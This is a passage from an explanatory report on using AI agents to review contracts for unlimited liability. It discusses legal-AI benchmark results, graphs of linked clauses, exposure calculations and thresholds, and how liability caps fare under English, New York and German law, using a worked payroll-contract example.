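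In the simplest test, four models had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. For inconsistencies within CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 90.1% of the altered contracts, but only 48.2% of its warnings were correct. The published figures imply that about half the contracts were unaltered and that the model also flagged roughly 95% of those. Always answering "yes" would have been right about half the time, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, with an accuracy of 53.4%.

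Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because real contracts often contain mistakes of their own. The other two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, are also old, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The benchmark tests each type of fault in isolation, which will remain a limitation with newer models. Roy Choudhury and colleagues point out that in real contracts one fault can cause another. For example, an ambiguous definition can create an inconsistency elsewhere.

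*ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on contracts that experienced lawyers had prepared by hand. The models did the final check before signing, which lawyers call scrubbing. The errors to catch include misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent language, so many of them damage the connections between clauses.

The published scores measure recall, which doesn't reflect false alarms, and are averaged so that each category of error counts equally. The best result differs between two versions of the abstract of *ContractScrub*. Only one model exceeds 60% in the version on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and only one reaches 75% in the version posted in August 2026. Even at 75%, the best model missed a quarter of the errors in an average category.

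These tests are useful, but they mostly cover contradictions and drafting errors, and the payroll defect is neither. Clauses 1, 9 and 12.2 are consistent, their cross-references are correct, and a court could give effect to all three. Together they clearly make liability for data breaches uncapped, which is a defect only because the supplier didn't want to accept it. An agent could score 100% at finding contradictions and still approve this contract, so a supplier also needs to test whether the agent can work out the combined effect of consistent clauses and compare it with the playbook.

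### Reviewing a graph of linked clauses

One way to help a model combine clauses is to map the connections between them before asking it anything. The map is a graph in which each clause is a point, and a link joins two clauses when one refers to the other or uses a term that the other defines. If each of 120 clauses has six links, the graph contains 360 links, joining about a twentieth of the 7,140 possible pairs.

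A program can find explicit references such as "subject to clause 10" by searching for clause numbers, but implicit references are harder to find. In the system for Con Edison's contracts, Topollai and colleagues prompt a language model to list each clause's key terms and any explicit or implicit references to other clauses. The system then includes the related clauses in the prompt for rewriting an unacceptable revision.

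*CONTRAVIS* (Sante, Lima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a graph helps a model find contradictions. The system links two paragraphs if one cites the other or if a small language model rates their meanings as sufficiently similar. It then gives GPT-4.1 the paragraphs with their links, which lawyers can also inspect on screen. GPT-4.1 reviewed four CUAD contracts, each with five planted contradictions, both with and without the graph.

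| Contract | Found without graph | Found with graph | False alarms without graph | False alarms with graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 pages | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 31 pages | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 47 pages | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 55 pages | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 6 | 13 |

The graph helped most with the two longest contracts, where the model found seven of the ten contradictions with it and two without it. False alarms and correct findings both roughly doubled, so the share of warnings that were correct barely changed (57% without the graph and 54% with it). This is a good trade-off for an approval agent, because a missed contradiction does more harm than a false alarm.

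However, the test favours the graph. GPT-4.1 wrote the contradictions from the most heavily linked paragraphs in the same kind of graph, using the paragraphs linked to them as context. Real drafting mistakes may not cluster where links are densest, as these did. The scoring was also generous, since a warning counted as correct if the text it quoted overlapped with a planted contradiction, whatever reason the model gave. The result is promising but far from settled, because the test used only 20 contradictions and one older model.

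Three contract lawyers also tried the system. They found it useful to see conflicting passages side by side, but only one would adopt it for their own work. One of the three noticed that it sometimes reported an exception to a rule as a contradiction. That would be a nuisance when reviewing liability terms, which contain many exceptions. An agent that made this mistake would flag clause 12.2 in every contract on the supplier's template, including those where the indemnity covers only intellectual-property claims.

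### Following the links in the payroll contract

The supplier's agent could use a graph to gather every clause that affects the cap:

1. Start from clause 12.1, which sets the cap.
2. Find the clauses that refer to it. Clause 12.2 does, by number.
3. Follow the references in those clauses. Clause 12.2 leads to clause 9.
4. Look up the terms that clause 9 depends on. "Breach of confidentiality" leads to clause 1.
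5. Give the model all four provisions together, and ask which losses are uncapped.

An agent that followed only one link would reach clause 12.2 and miss the other two. An agent that followed every link might collect the whole contract, because almost every clause uses terms such as "Supplier" and "Agreement". The supplier can avoid this by telling the agent to ignore definitions that only name the parties or the document. This carries a small risk, because a definition of "Supplier" that included subcontractors would make the supplier responsible for their mistakes too.

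The fourth step is the most likely to fail. Clause 1 defines "Confidential Information", but clause 9 uses only the ordinary word "confidentiality", so a search for the exact defined term would not link them. The two clauses might also score low on similarity, because one describes a type of information and the other is a promise to pay.

A graph is better at revealing broken links, such as a carve-out that refers to a deleted cap. A simple program could report these without legal judgement. It could also list every schedule, policy and web page that the contract mentions but the agent hasn't received.

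Even a complete graph only collects the relevant text, and the model still has to work out the clauses' combined effect. A second check can start from an event instead of a clause. The agent describes a plausible incident, such as a hacker copying the payroll records, and asks the model who must pay, under which clauses and up to what limit. This check doesn't depend on the graph, so it can expose a link that the program missed, but it can't cover incidents that nobody thought to include.

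### Repairing the defect

The supplier's agent can fix the payroll contract by redlining "clause 9" in clause 12.2 to "clause 9(a)". Intellectual-property claims then remain uncapped, as the playbook allows. The customer keeps its indemnity for breaches of confidentiality, but the cap now applies to it.

Deleting clause 9(b) would also work, but it would remove the protection the customer asked for. Deleting "including Customer Data" from clause 1 would change nothing, because the definition would still cover all non-public information the customer discloses, and pay records are non-public. An agent that only checked whether the words "Customer Data" had gone would wrongly report the defect as fixed.

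The agent should therefore repeat its questions about the whole contract after every redline, including its own. For example, the customer might accept the change to clause 12.2 and attach a data-protection schedule that promises full compensation for lost records and prevails over the main agreement. Liability for data breaches would then be uncapped again, even though clause 12.2 reads as the supplier wanted.

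## What counts as unlimited liability

Liability is unlimited when at least one kind of loss has no effective cap. By this definition, the payroll supplier has unlimited liability for leaked pay records. The contract never uses the word "unlimited", so an agent needs a test that doesn't depend on that word.

For each kind of loss, the agent can check whether the contract contains a cap that meets four conditions:

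- It covers that kind of loss.
- It fixes an amount that the parties can work out.
- No carve-out or other clause lifts it for that kind of loss.
- It holds under the governing law.

If no cap meets all four, liability for that loss is unlimited. This can happen in four ways.

| Source | Invented example | What the agent has to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Express words | "The Supplier is liable without limit for loss of data" | Whether any such sentence appears, including in a schedule |
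| Silence | The contract has no cap, or caps liability at "the sum in Schedule 3", which is blank | That no working cap exists anywhere |
| Carve-out | Clause 12.2 of the payroll contract | Which losses the carve-out reaches through other clauses |
| Cap that the law won't uphold | A cap that includes liability for the supplier's own fraud | What the governing law allows |

A text search can reliably find only express words. The contract doesn't show whether the law upholds a liability cap, so the agent needs a lawyer's advice on that.

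### A cap that fails for some losses

New England Country Foods hired VanLaw to make a barbecue sauce that New England sold to the grocery chain Trader Joe's. Their contract excluded liability for lost profits and capped each company's liability at 24 months' revenue from the products, using whichever company's revenue was greater. When talks about renewing the contract failed, New England sued for $6 million, alleging that VanLaw had secretly promised Trader Joe's a copy of the sauce. A federal court dismissed the case because of the limits in the contract.

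Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a contract cannot limit damages for wilfully injuring another person or their property. Justice Liu (2025) confirmed this for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, rejecting VanLaw's argument that two companies should be free to bargain over such limits. The section refers to contracts that "exempt" someone from responsibility, while VanLaw's contract only reduced what it would pay. The court decided that a partial limit was invalid too, because otherwise companies could agree a price in advance for deliberate harm.

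The court assumed, without deciding, that VanLaw's alleged conduct was wilful injury. Its ruling concerned duties that exist independently of the contract, which it distinguished from claims for breach of contract. A single cap can therefore be effective for one kind of loss and void for another, so the agent has to test each kind separately.

### When the contract has no cap

If a contract doesn't limit liability, a party that breaks it normally owes ordinary damages, which are meant to put the other party in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed. The law still limits these damages. Under the rule from *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, a party doesn't owe compensation for losses it had no reason to foresee when it made the contract. The injured party also has to prove its loss with reasonable certainty.

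Suppose the payroll supplier had no cap on its liability and paid a customer's staff a week late. It could foresee that the customer would have to arrange emergency payments, but probably not that the delay would cause a bank to withdraw from financing the customer's $10 million acquisition. If the customer had explained that risk in an email before signing, the supplier might owe much more, even though the contract's wording would be the same. An agent that has only the contract can't estimate how much the supplier might owe.

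Foreseeability is also a weak protection for a company that knows its customer's business well. In 1983 the construction company Perini agreed to manage the renovation of the Sands casino in Atlantic City for a fee of $600,000 plus expenses. The work included an ornamental glass façade to attract people from the boardwalk. The renovation ran late, and the Sands claimed the profits it would have made if Perini had finished on time. Arbitrators voted two to one to award the Sands more than $14.5 million, over 24 times Perini's fee.

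Perini asked the courts to set the award aside. It argued that neither company had contemplated lost profits and that it would never have accepted such a risk for $600,000. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the award in *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, Inc.* (1992), with Justice O'Hern writing for the majority. Perini knew that the Sands wanted the façade to increase its profits and that summer was the busiest season, so the arbitrators could reasonably find that Perini had foreseen the loss.

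The size of the fee didn't help Perini either. Some American courts may reduce damages that are extremely disproportionate to the price, but this is rare, especially when companies have signed a detailed contract, so a supplier can't rely on a low price to limit its liability. O'Hern discusses a case in which a court reduced the damages after a company that had charged $150 faced a claim for $2.4 million, 16,000 times its fee. In another case, an estate agent with a $300 fee owed about 200 times that amount.

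The law firm McElroy, Deutsch, Mulvaney & Carpenter concludes in *The Timeless Lessons of Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, Inc* that Perini needed a waiver of consequential damages, in which the parties give up claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. The firm says the American Institute of Architects responded to the case by adding a mutual waiver to its standard construction terms in 1997. Roy Choudhury and colleagues also attribute the $14.5 million liability to the missing waiver, to show how much an omission can cost.

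That explanation is reasonable but slightly too simple. The court classed lost profits as consequential damages, so a waiver would probably have prevented the award. However, the judgment suggests Perini might also have negotiated a clause excluding damages for delay or one fixing them in advance. A cap would also have limited the award. A waiver alone would have left Perini with unlimited liability for direct losses, such as the cost of repairing bad work, so an agent shouldn't record a waiver as a cap.

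The case is also a limited guide to what a judge would award, because the New Jersey Supreme Court asked only whether the arbitrators had made a gross and unmistakable error. The majority was "troubled by the magnitude of this award" but let it stand. In *Tretina Printing, Inc. v. Fitzpatrick & Assocs., Inc.*, the same court later adopted the Chief Justice's separate opinion in *Perini* as its rule for reviewing private awards. A company that accepts both arbitration and uncapped liability should therefore expect little help from the courts if the arbitrators award too much.

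### Unlimited, but not infinite

A party with unlimited liability still owes no more than the loss the law requires it to cover. If a leak costs the payroll customer $2 million, the supplier owes $2 million. The supplier's assets and insurance also limit what the customer receives. A supplier with $5 million in assets and insurance combined can't pay an $8 million claim in full.

This limit does little to help the supplier, because a claim for $8 million would ruin it as surely as one for $80 million. It matters more to the customer, because an unlimited promise from a small company may be worth less than a promise capped at $10 million from a large, well-insured one.

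A capped liability can also ruin a supplier, for example if the cap is $6 million and the supplier has only $5 million. Some uncapped liabilities are trivial, such as a promise to replace any door pass that the supplier's staff lose at the customer's office. An agent should therefore report both whether a liability is capped and how large the loss could plausibly be. A program that recorded every uncapped liability as infinite couldn't distinguish the door passes from the pay records.

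### Why "never approve unlimited liability" fails

An agent that literally followed the rule "never approve unlimited liability" would reject ordinary contracts under English law. Section 2(1) of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from using a contract to "exclude or restrict" its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, so a cap has no effect on those claims. Section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains the same prohibition for consumer contracts.

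English law also prevents a party from excluding liability for its own fraud in persuading the other side to sign, as the House of Lords confirmed in *HIH Casualty and General Insurance Limited and others v Chase Manhattan Bank* (2003). A company that sells goods can't limit its liability for having no right to sell them.

The rule can also lead an agent to choose the worse of two clauses. Compare these invented examples:

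- "The Supplier's total liability, including for death caused by its negligence, shall not exceed $200,000."
- "The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed $200,000, except for fraud and for death or personal injury caused by its negligence."

Under the Act, the supplier has unlimited liability for deaths caused by its negligence whichever clause the contract uses, but only the second clause describes that liability accurately. An agent that checked only the wording would approve the first clause and reject the second. An agent that also took the Act into account would reject both, along with every other contract to which section 2(1) applies.

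A better rule names the kinds of loss that may be uncapped:

*Approve the contract only if every uncapped kind of loss is on the permitted list, and the caps on all other losses add up to no more than the playbook's limit. Escalate if the answer for any kind of loss is unknown and could change the result.*

The payroll supplier's playbook already has such a list, which contains death or injury, fraud, and third-party intellectual-property claims. The first two are there mainly because the supplier can't avoid unlimited liability for them. Accepting it for intellectual-property claims is a commercial choice that the supplier's managers could reverse.

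Section 2(1) covers death and injury caused by negligence, but the playbook permits uncapped liability for any "death or injury". A customer could therefore add a clause making the supplier liable without limit for every injury at the customer's office, even when the supplier had been careful, and the agent would accept it. The supplier should change the entry to "death or personal injury caused by the Supplier's negligence". The "fraud" entry should similarly cover only fraud by the supplier or people for whom it is responsible.

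Many contracts use a general exception instead, such as "Nothing in this Agreement limits liability that cannot lawfully be limited". This gives away only what the law already requires, but what the law requires depends on which law governs the contract. In California the exception would include wilful injury, which isn't on the supplier's list. The agent should accept the exception only if a lawyer has listed what it covers under the contract's governing law.

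The list doesn't have to match the law exactly. When parties choose English law for a contract that would otherwise fall under foreign law, section 2(1) doesn't apply, and the supplier could lawfully cap its liability for injuries. The agent could still approve a contract without that cap, because the listed losses may be uncapped but don't have to be.

### Calculating exposure

Exposure is the most a party could owe under a contract, worked out separately for each kind of loss. An agent can calculate it in five steps:

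1. List the kinds of loss that the contract could cause. The playbook should supply a standard list, and the agent should add any that are specific to the deal.
2. Find the cap that covers each kind, and work out the highest amount it could reach.
3. Look for carve-outs, indemnities and other clauses that lift the cap, and check whether the governing law upholds it.
4. Mark each kind as a sum, uncapped or unknown.
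5. Add up the sums, counting a cap only once if several kinds of loss share it. List the uncapped and unknown kinds separately, because they can't be included in a total.

The table applies these steps to the payroll contract, assuming that clause 12.1 sets one cap for all claims, and that English law is validated for this type of contract and includes section 2(1). The repair from the previous section changes "clause 9" in clause 12.2 to "clause 9(a)".

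| Kind of loss | Customer's edits, but English law | English law after the repair | Customer's edits, German law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late or incorrect pay | $200,000 | $200,000 | Unknown |
| Leaked pay records | Uncapped | Shares the $200,000 cap | Uncapped |
| Third-party intellectual-property claims | Uncapped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Death or injury caused by negligence | Uncapped | Uncapped | Unknown |
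| Fraud by the supplier | Uncapped | Uncapped | Unknown |
| Combined | $200,000, and four uncapped kinds | $200,000, and three uncapped kinds | Two uncapped and three unknown kinds |
| Meets the liability positions? | No: leaked records aren't on the permitted list | Yes | No, for the same reason |

Some of the unknowns under German law don't affect the decision. Liability for death caused by negligence might be capped at $200,000 or uncapped, but the playbook permits both. Liability for late or incorrect pay does affect it, because the playbook requires a cap and no lawyer has confirmed that this one would hold. Fixing clause 12.2 would therefore not be enough to make the German version acceptable.

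Suppose the customer has 40,000 employees and each leaked record costs $50 to deal with, including notifying the employee and settling claims. The $50 is assumed for illustration.

40,000 × $50 = $2,000,000

A liable party owes the full loss unless its liability is capped, in which case it owes no more than the cap. Under clause 12.2 as it stands, the supplier would owe the full $2 million loss, which equals ten years' fees. After the repair it would owe at most $200,000 and the customer would bear the other $1.8 million, so the customer has a good reason to resist the repair.

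The $2 million is an estimate of the loss from one incident, so the agent shouldn't replace "uncapped" with it in the table. At $5 per record the loss would be $200,000, the same as the cap, and at $200 it would be $8 million. The estimate helps a manager decide whether to make an exception, but the contract has no cap on this loss whichever figure is right.

### Choosing a threshold

The playbook must include a threshold to compare with the exposure the agent calculates. The usual starting point is the price. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), most technology contracts cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer has paid, or sometimes at the fees payable. The payroll supplier could use a multiple of the fees, as its playbook does now, or one of the alternatives below, which use invented amounts.

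| Threshold | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple of fees | 24 months' fees, or $400,000 | The supplier takes more risk only when it earns more | Fees may have little connection with the possible loss |
| Fixed sum | $500,000 per contract | Managers can compare it directly with what the company can afford | It allows the same risk for a $10,000 contract as for a $1 million one |
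| Insurance cover | The $1 million limit of the supplier's policy | Money is more likely to be available for the claim | The policy may exclude the loss, and other claims may have used it up |
| Separate cap for data loss | $200,000 for most losses and $1 million for data | The customer gets more protection where it needs it | The supplier's total exposure is higher, and the parties may dispute which cap applies |

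A cap based on fees may not reflect the customer's potential losses. If the supplier in the payroll contract halved its price, a cap of 12 months' fees would fall to $100,000, but the number of employee records would stay the same. Clifford Chance similarly notes that a customer's losses under a contract for AI agents can be many times the subscription fees, and it advises customers to seek higher caps and wider indemnities for valuable deals. Suppliers can therefore expect more edits like clause 9(b), and an agent that can offer only a fee-based cap will often reach a deadlock.

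A fixed sum works well as an upper limit on a fee-based threshold. The supplier could accept a cap of 24 months' fees or $500,000, whichever is lower. The payroll contract would still have a limit of $400,000, but a customer that paid $1 million a year couldn't get a $2 million cap without a manager's approval.

Insurance can also affect whether a cap is valid. Under the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a cap in a company's standard terms may have to be reasonable, and the company relying on it has to show that it is. If the cap is a sum of money, the court must consider what resources the company could expect to have and how far it could have insured itself. A supplier that could easily buy $5 million of cover may therefore find a $200,000 cap harder to defend than a supplier that couldn't.

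A separate cap for data loss is probably the best compromise for the payroll deal. With a $1 million cap, the customer would recover half of the assumed $2 million loss, and the supplier would know its maximum liability. The contract has to specify whether this cap is added to the general one, for a total of $1.2 million, or includes everything payable under it, for a total of $1 million. Both totals exceed the playbook's $400,000, so the agent could suggest the compromise to a manager but couldn't offer it to the customer.

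### Many acceptable contracts, one intolerable total

A threshold for each contract doesn't limit the company's total exposure. Suppose the payroll supplier could survive losses of up to $5 million, and its agent approves contracts that each cap liability at $400,000, as the playbook allows. Thirteen of these contracts bring the total to $5.2 million, which is more than the supplier could survive. With 100, it could owe $40 million.

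Whether that total is realistic depends on what causes the claims. Suppose each contract has a 1% chance per year of a claim that reaches the cap.

| Cause of the claims | Expected cost per year | Chance of losing more than $5 million in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated mistakes at each customer | $400,000 | Less than one in a billion |
| A single fault that affects every customer | $400,000 | 1% |

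The expected cost is the same in both cases, but unrelated mistakes almost never produce 13 claims in one year, while a shared fault produces 100 at once. All the supplier's customers use the same payroll software, so a shared fault is a serious possibility. A consultancy that did different work for each client would have less reason to worry about one.

Insurance doesn't remove the problem if all the contracts depend on the same policy. An agent could compare each $400,000 cap with a $5 million policy and conclude every time that the insurer would cover it. If the policy pays at most $5 million a year, it would cover an eighth of the $40 million in claims from a fault that affected all 100 customers.

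The supplier can deal with this by keeping a register of the caps it has already accepted and telling the agent how much of the $5 million remains. After twelve contracts capped at $400,000 each, $200,000 is left. The agent could approve a cap of 12 months' fees for the next customer but would have to escalate a cap of 24 months' fees, even though it had approved the same clause twelve times before.

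A limit on the sum of all caps may be too strict for a growing business. Even with caps of $200,000, this supplier would have to stop at 25 customers. Its managers could instead limit what any one incident could cost, for example by grouping customers whose records are on the same server. This allows more contracts, but it depends on the groups being independent, and a fault in the software itself would still affect all of them.

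The register should record how many contracts contain each uncapped promise, because an uncapped liability can't be entered as a sum. Managers can then use the count to decide when to stop offering that promise. For example, the supplier's playbook allows every customer unlimited protection against intellectual-property claims, and a patent owner could bring the same claim against all 100 customers.

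## What it means for a jurisdiction to be validated

In the previous section, three of the payroll supplier's possible liabilities under German law were unknown because no lawyer had checked the playbook under that law. To fill such gaps, an agent needs to know which law applies to the contract and whether a qualified lawyer has tested the playbook's positions under it. Clause 18 provides only part of this information.

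### Law, forum, seat and place of performance

People use "jurisdiction" for several different features of a contract. For example, English law might govern a payroll contract, while disputes go to arbitration seated in Singapore and the supplier pays staff who work in Germany.

- The governing law is English, so English law determines whether the cap is valid and how much a party owes for a breach.
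- The forum is an arbitral tribunal, so no ordinary court hears the dispute itself.
- The seat is Singapore, the legal home of the arbitration. Singapore's courts supervise the process and can set an award aside, even if every hearing takes place somewhere else.
- The place of performance is Germany, where local rules may regulate or forbid some of the work.

An agent that recorded only "jurisdiction: Singapore" would leave out the fact that matters most for the cap.

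*Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I, determines which law governs a contract in most of the European Union. It lets the parties choose a law for only part of a contract, or change their choice later, so a database entry that lists one governing law can be wrong if a schedule names a different one. If the parties choose none, the law of the service provider's home country normally applies. The payroll contract would therefore still have a governing law if clause 18 were deleted, but an agent that read only the contract might not be able to identify it.

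Rome I doesn't cover agreements to use a particular court or to arbitrate, so a lawyer who has checked the playbook under English law hasn't necessarily checked the forum clause.

### When the parties' choice isn't enough

Suppose a German supplier and a German customer sign the contract in Munich, all the work takes place in Germany, and they choose English law. Under article 3(3) of Rome I, if everything else relevant to the situation is in one country, any rules of that country that parties can't contract out of still apply. Germany's rules on standard terms are of this kind, so a court would still test the supplier's cap against them. Sending disputes to a London court wouldn't change this, because the recitals in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) apply the rule whether or not the parties also choose a court. Changing "German"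 back to "English" in clause 18 would therefore achieve little for these two companies.

If the supplier is in London and does much of the work there, the situation is no longer confined to Germany. Article 3(3) then doesn't apply, and the choice of English law can displace the German rules on standard terms. Only a narrower group of rules still applies whatever law the parties choose. Article 9 calls these overriding mandatory provisions and defines them as rules that a country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests. Max-EuP 2012's *Overriding Mandatory Provisions*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, explains that they pursue public goals rather than balance the interests of two contracting parties. Rules protecting one business from another's standard terms therefore don't normally qualify, but financial sanctions do. If the EU had frozen the assets of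 someone on the customer's payroll, a German court could enforce the freeze even though English law governed the contract.

An agent can't tell which of these situations applies without knowing where the companies are and where the work takes place. The payroll contract's five clauses don't include either fact.

A model can quote the Rome I Regulation accurately and still be wrong about whether it applies in England. A recital in the 2008 text states that the United Kingdom isn't taking part, but the UK joined soon afterwards and kept its own version after leaving the EU.

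### The validation record

The supplier counts a law as validated only if a qualified lawyer has checked the playbook under it. A company can store the result of that check as a short record, which a program can later compare with each contract. The payroll supplier's record for English law might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Governing law | England and Wales |
| Contract type | Payroll software for business customers, on the supplier's template |
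| Facts assumed | The supplier is based in England and has $1 million of liability insurance |
| Playbook version | Version 7, all three positions |
| Checked by | A named solicitor qualified in England and Wales |
| Checked on | 2 March 2026 |
| Expires | 1 March 2027 |

The law counts as validated for a contract only if every field matches the contract. A contract under "UK law" doesn't clearly fit, because the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* has separate parts for Scotland and for the rest of the UK. If the supplier started selling to consumers, the contract type would no longer match. If it cut its standard cap from 12 months' fees to three months' fees, the solicitor's opinion on the old cap wouldn't cover the new one.

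Each record has an expiry date because the law changes. In Germany, the coalition parties promised in their 2025 agreement to relax the standard-terms rules for contracts between large companies, so advice from 2024 may need checking. Translations also go out of date. One English copy of Gesetze im Internet's *German Civil Code* (2002) includes amendments only up to August 2021. The supplier should also suspend a record before it expires if an important judgment or statute appears.

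A jurisdiction's place on an approved list is much weaker evidence. Someone may have listed Germany because the company has customers there, or because German courts have a good reputation, without checking whether the cap would be enforced. Germany could count as a well-established commercial jurisdiction, the green example in Anthropic's review instructions, yet the payroll supplier's cap would probably fail there.

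A model's apparent knowledge of a law is no substitute for the record. A model may explain the German Civil Code fluently, but its explanation doesn't come with a date, a defined contract type or a lawyer who is responsible for it. The solicitor named in the record can also be wrong, but they examined these particular positions, and the supplier can ask them what their opinion depends on.

### One cap under three laws

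A cap between businesses faces a different test in England, New York and Germany.

**England.** Under the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a liability cap in a company's standard terms must be reasonable. So must a negotiated cap on liability for negligence, which includes careless breach of contract. The court judges reasonableness by what the parties knew or should have known when they made the contract, so a large loss doesn't by itself make a cap unreasonable.

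Whether a liability cap is reasonable depends heavily on the facts, as two software cases show. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*, decided in the 1990s, faulty software overstated a council's population, so the council set a local tax too low. The courts rejected the supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price paid, because two experienced companies with similar bargaining power had agreed to it. The payroll supplier's cap of a year's fees resembles the one in *Watford*, but a solicitor would want to know about the supplier's insurance before calling the cap reasonable.

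The customer's edits may also matter. In *African Export-Import Bank v Shebah* (2017), the Court of Appeal decided that a contract may fall outside the rule on standard terms if the parties have made more than insubstantial changes to those terms. The payroll customer rewrote the indemnity and the choice of law, so its contract arguably falls outside the rule, though the test for negligence would still apply.

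Section 26 of the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977* exempts international supply contracts from the Act's limits. The exemption applies if the contract passes ownership or possession of goods, the parties have their places of business in different states, and there is a further cross-border element, such as transport of the goods between states. Lord Justice Moore-Bick (2009), in *Trident Turboprop (Dublin) Ltd v First Flight Couriers Ltd*, applied this to two aircraft leases that were negotiated and signed in England, where the aircraft were also delivered. He found it enough that both parties expected the aircraft to cross borders in use. The lessor could therefore rely on its exclusion clauses without showing that they were reasonable.

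Supplying online payroll software probably doesn't involve transferring goods, so section 26 wouldn't help this supplier. Section 27 might, because it also removes the reasonableness test when English law applies only because the parties chose it. Irish law would normally govern an Irish supplier's services, so by choosing English law the supplier could avoid a test that an English supplier using identical wording would face. The record therefore includes the facts the solicitor assumed.

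**New York** courts generally enforce a liability cap agreed between two businesses and apply no general test of reasonableness. The main exception is for serious misconduct. In *Sommer v Federal Signal* (1992), an alarm company's dispatcher had failed to report a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper. The state's highest court held that a company cannot exclude its liability for gross negligence, or limit it to a nominal sum. Gross negligence means conduct that shows reckless indifference to others' rights. In *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litigation* (2020), a case about mortgage securities, the same court held that in claims for breach of contract this rule applies only to complete exclusions and nominal limits. The $200,000 payroll cap would be hard to call nominal, so a court might enforce it even in a case of gross negligence.

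Intentional wrongdoing also makes a liability cap unenforceable, but not every deliberate breach counts as intentional wrongdoing. In *Metropolitan Life v Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier abandoned a contract because it had become unprofitable. The court still enforced the contract's limit on damages because the supplier had acted in its own economic interest, not to harm the customer.

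Choosing New York law may also require a minimum contract size. A state statute lets companies with no connection to New York choose its law for transactions worth at least $250,000. The payroll contract is worth $200,000 for one year and $400,000 for two, so its length could determine whether the supplier can rely on that statute.

Germany's Civil Code distinguishes between standard terms, which one party presents ready-made, and terms that both parties have negotiated. A negotiated liability cap is usually valid except for deliberate breaches, but a cap in standard terms has to pass a much stricter test.

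| | England | New York | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap in the supplier's standard terms | Valid if reasonable | Usually valid | Often invalid |
| Negotiated cap | Usually valid, but must be reasonable for negligence | Usually valid | Usually valid |
| Gross negligence | Counts as negligence, so the cap must be reasonable | Defeats exclusions and nominal caps | Defeats a standard cap, but not a negotiated one |
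| Deliberate breach | Depends on the wording and on reasonableness | Defeats the cap if truly wrongful, but not if merely self-interested | Defeats the cap |

Even for an ordinary careless mistake, the same sentence can therefore limit the supplier's liability in New York and leave it uncapped in Germany.

### The payroll contract under German law

A German lawyer would first ask whether clause 12.1 is a standard term. Section 305 of the Civil Code defines a standard term as one that a party has prepared for use in many contracts and presents to the other side. The clause comes from the supplier's template, so it almost certainly qualifies. The customer changed clauses 9 and 18, but negotiation exempts only the terms that the parties actually negotiated.

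Section 310 relaxes some of the standard-terms rules for contracts between businesses but keeps the general test in section 307. That test, which appears in English in *Title 2. Default by the obligee*, makes a standard term ineffective if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party, contrary to good faith. Clause 12.1 limits the supplier's total liability, with no exception for deliberate harm, gross negligence or personal injury. Section 309 forbids such limits in consumer contracts. In 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an exclusion covering gross fault and personal injury was invalid between businesses too. The payroll cap in clause 12.1 would probably fail for the same reason.

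The supplier couldn't solve this just by adding exceptions for serious misconduct. German courts also restrict caps on careless breaches of a contract's essential duties, and normally require the cap to cover the foreseeable loss typical for that kind of contract. Paying staff correctly and on time is an essential duty of a payroll supplier, and a year's fees may be less than the typical loss from failing to do so. Adding "to the extent permitted by law" wouldn't normally make the clause valid either, because courts tend to find such wording too unclear for a standard term.

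If the cap fails, section 306 keeps the rest of the contract in force and replaces the cap with the statutory rules, under which a party at fault owes the whole loss. The court doesn't reduce the cap to the broadest version that would have been valid, so a supplier whose cap goes too far has no limit on its liability, even for ordinary mistakes, where it could lawfully have set one.

Suppose a careless configuration error delays one month's pay, and the customer reimburses each of its 40,000 employees $15 for bank charges.

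40,000 × $15 = $600,000

With a valid cap, the supplier would owe $200,000. If clause 12.1 is ineffective, the supplier would owe $600,000, and a worse error could cost more. Liability for late pay would be uncapped, which the playbook doesn't allow.

The customer's new indemnity for breaches of confidentiality might also fail. If the customer puts the same wording in all its supplier contracts, the indemnity is the customer's standard term, and section 307 would protect the supplier. A court might object that the wording makes the supplier pay for leaks it couldn't have prevented. But striking out the indemnity would not restore the cap, so the supplier would still have unlimited liability for a leak it caused carelessly.

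This analysis suggests that the "unknown" for late pay should probably read "uncapped", which is useful to whoever receives the escalation. It doesn't validate German law, and a German lawyer still has to confirm the change for this contract.

### If the parties had negotiated the cap

The result would be different if the supplier and customer had negotiated clause 12.1 individually. German courts accept that they did only if the supplier seriously offered to change the core of the clause and gave the customer a real chance to influence it. A sentence stating that the parties negotiated every term isn't enough.

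Suppose the customer asks for no cap on liability, the supplier offers a cap of 18 months' fees or a higher cap at a higher price, and the customer chooses 18 months at the original price. The change to the text and the record of the offers would be good evidence of negotiation. If the supplier's agent explained the template cap and the customer accepted it, their exchange would be poor evidence, however long it lasted.

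An AI agent with strict limits could make this harder to prove. If the playbook doesn't let the agent change the cap and nobody else joins the discussion, the customer could argue that the clause was never open to negotiation. A supplier that wants a negotiated cap under German law should therefore involve someone with authority to change it, and keep the correspondence.

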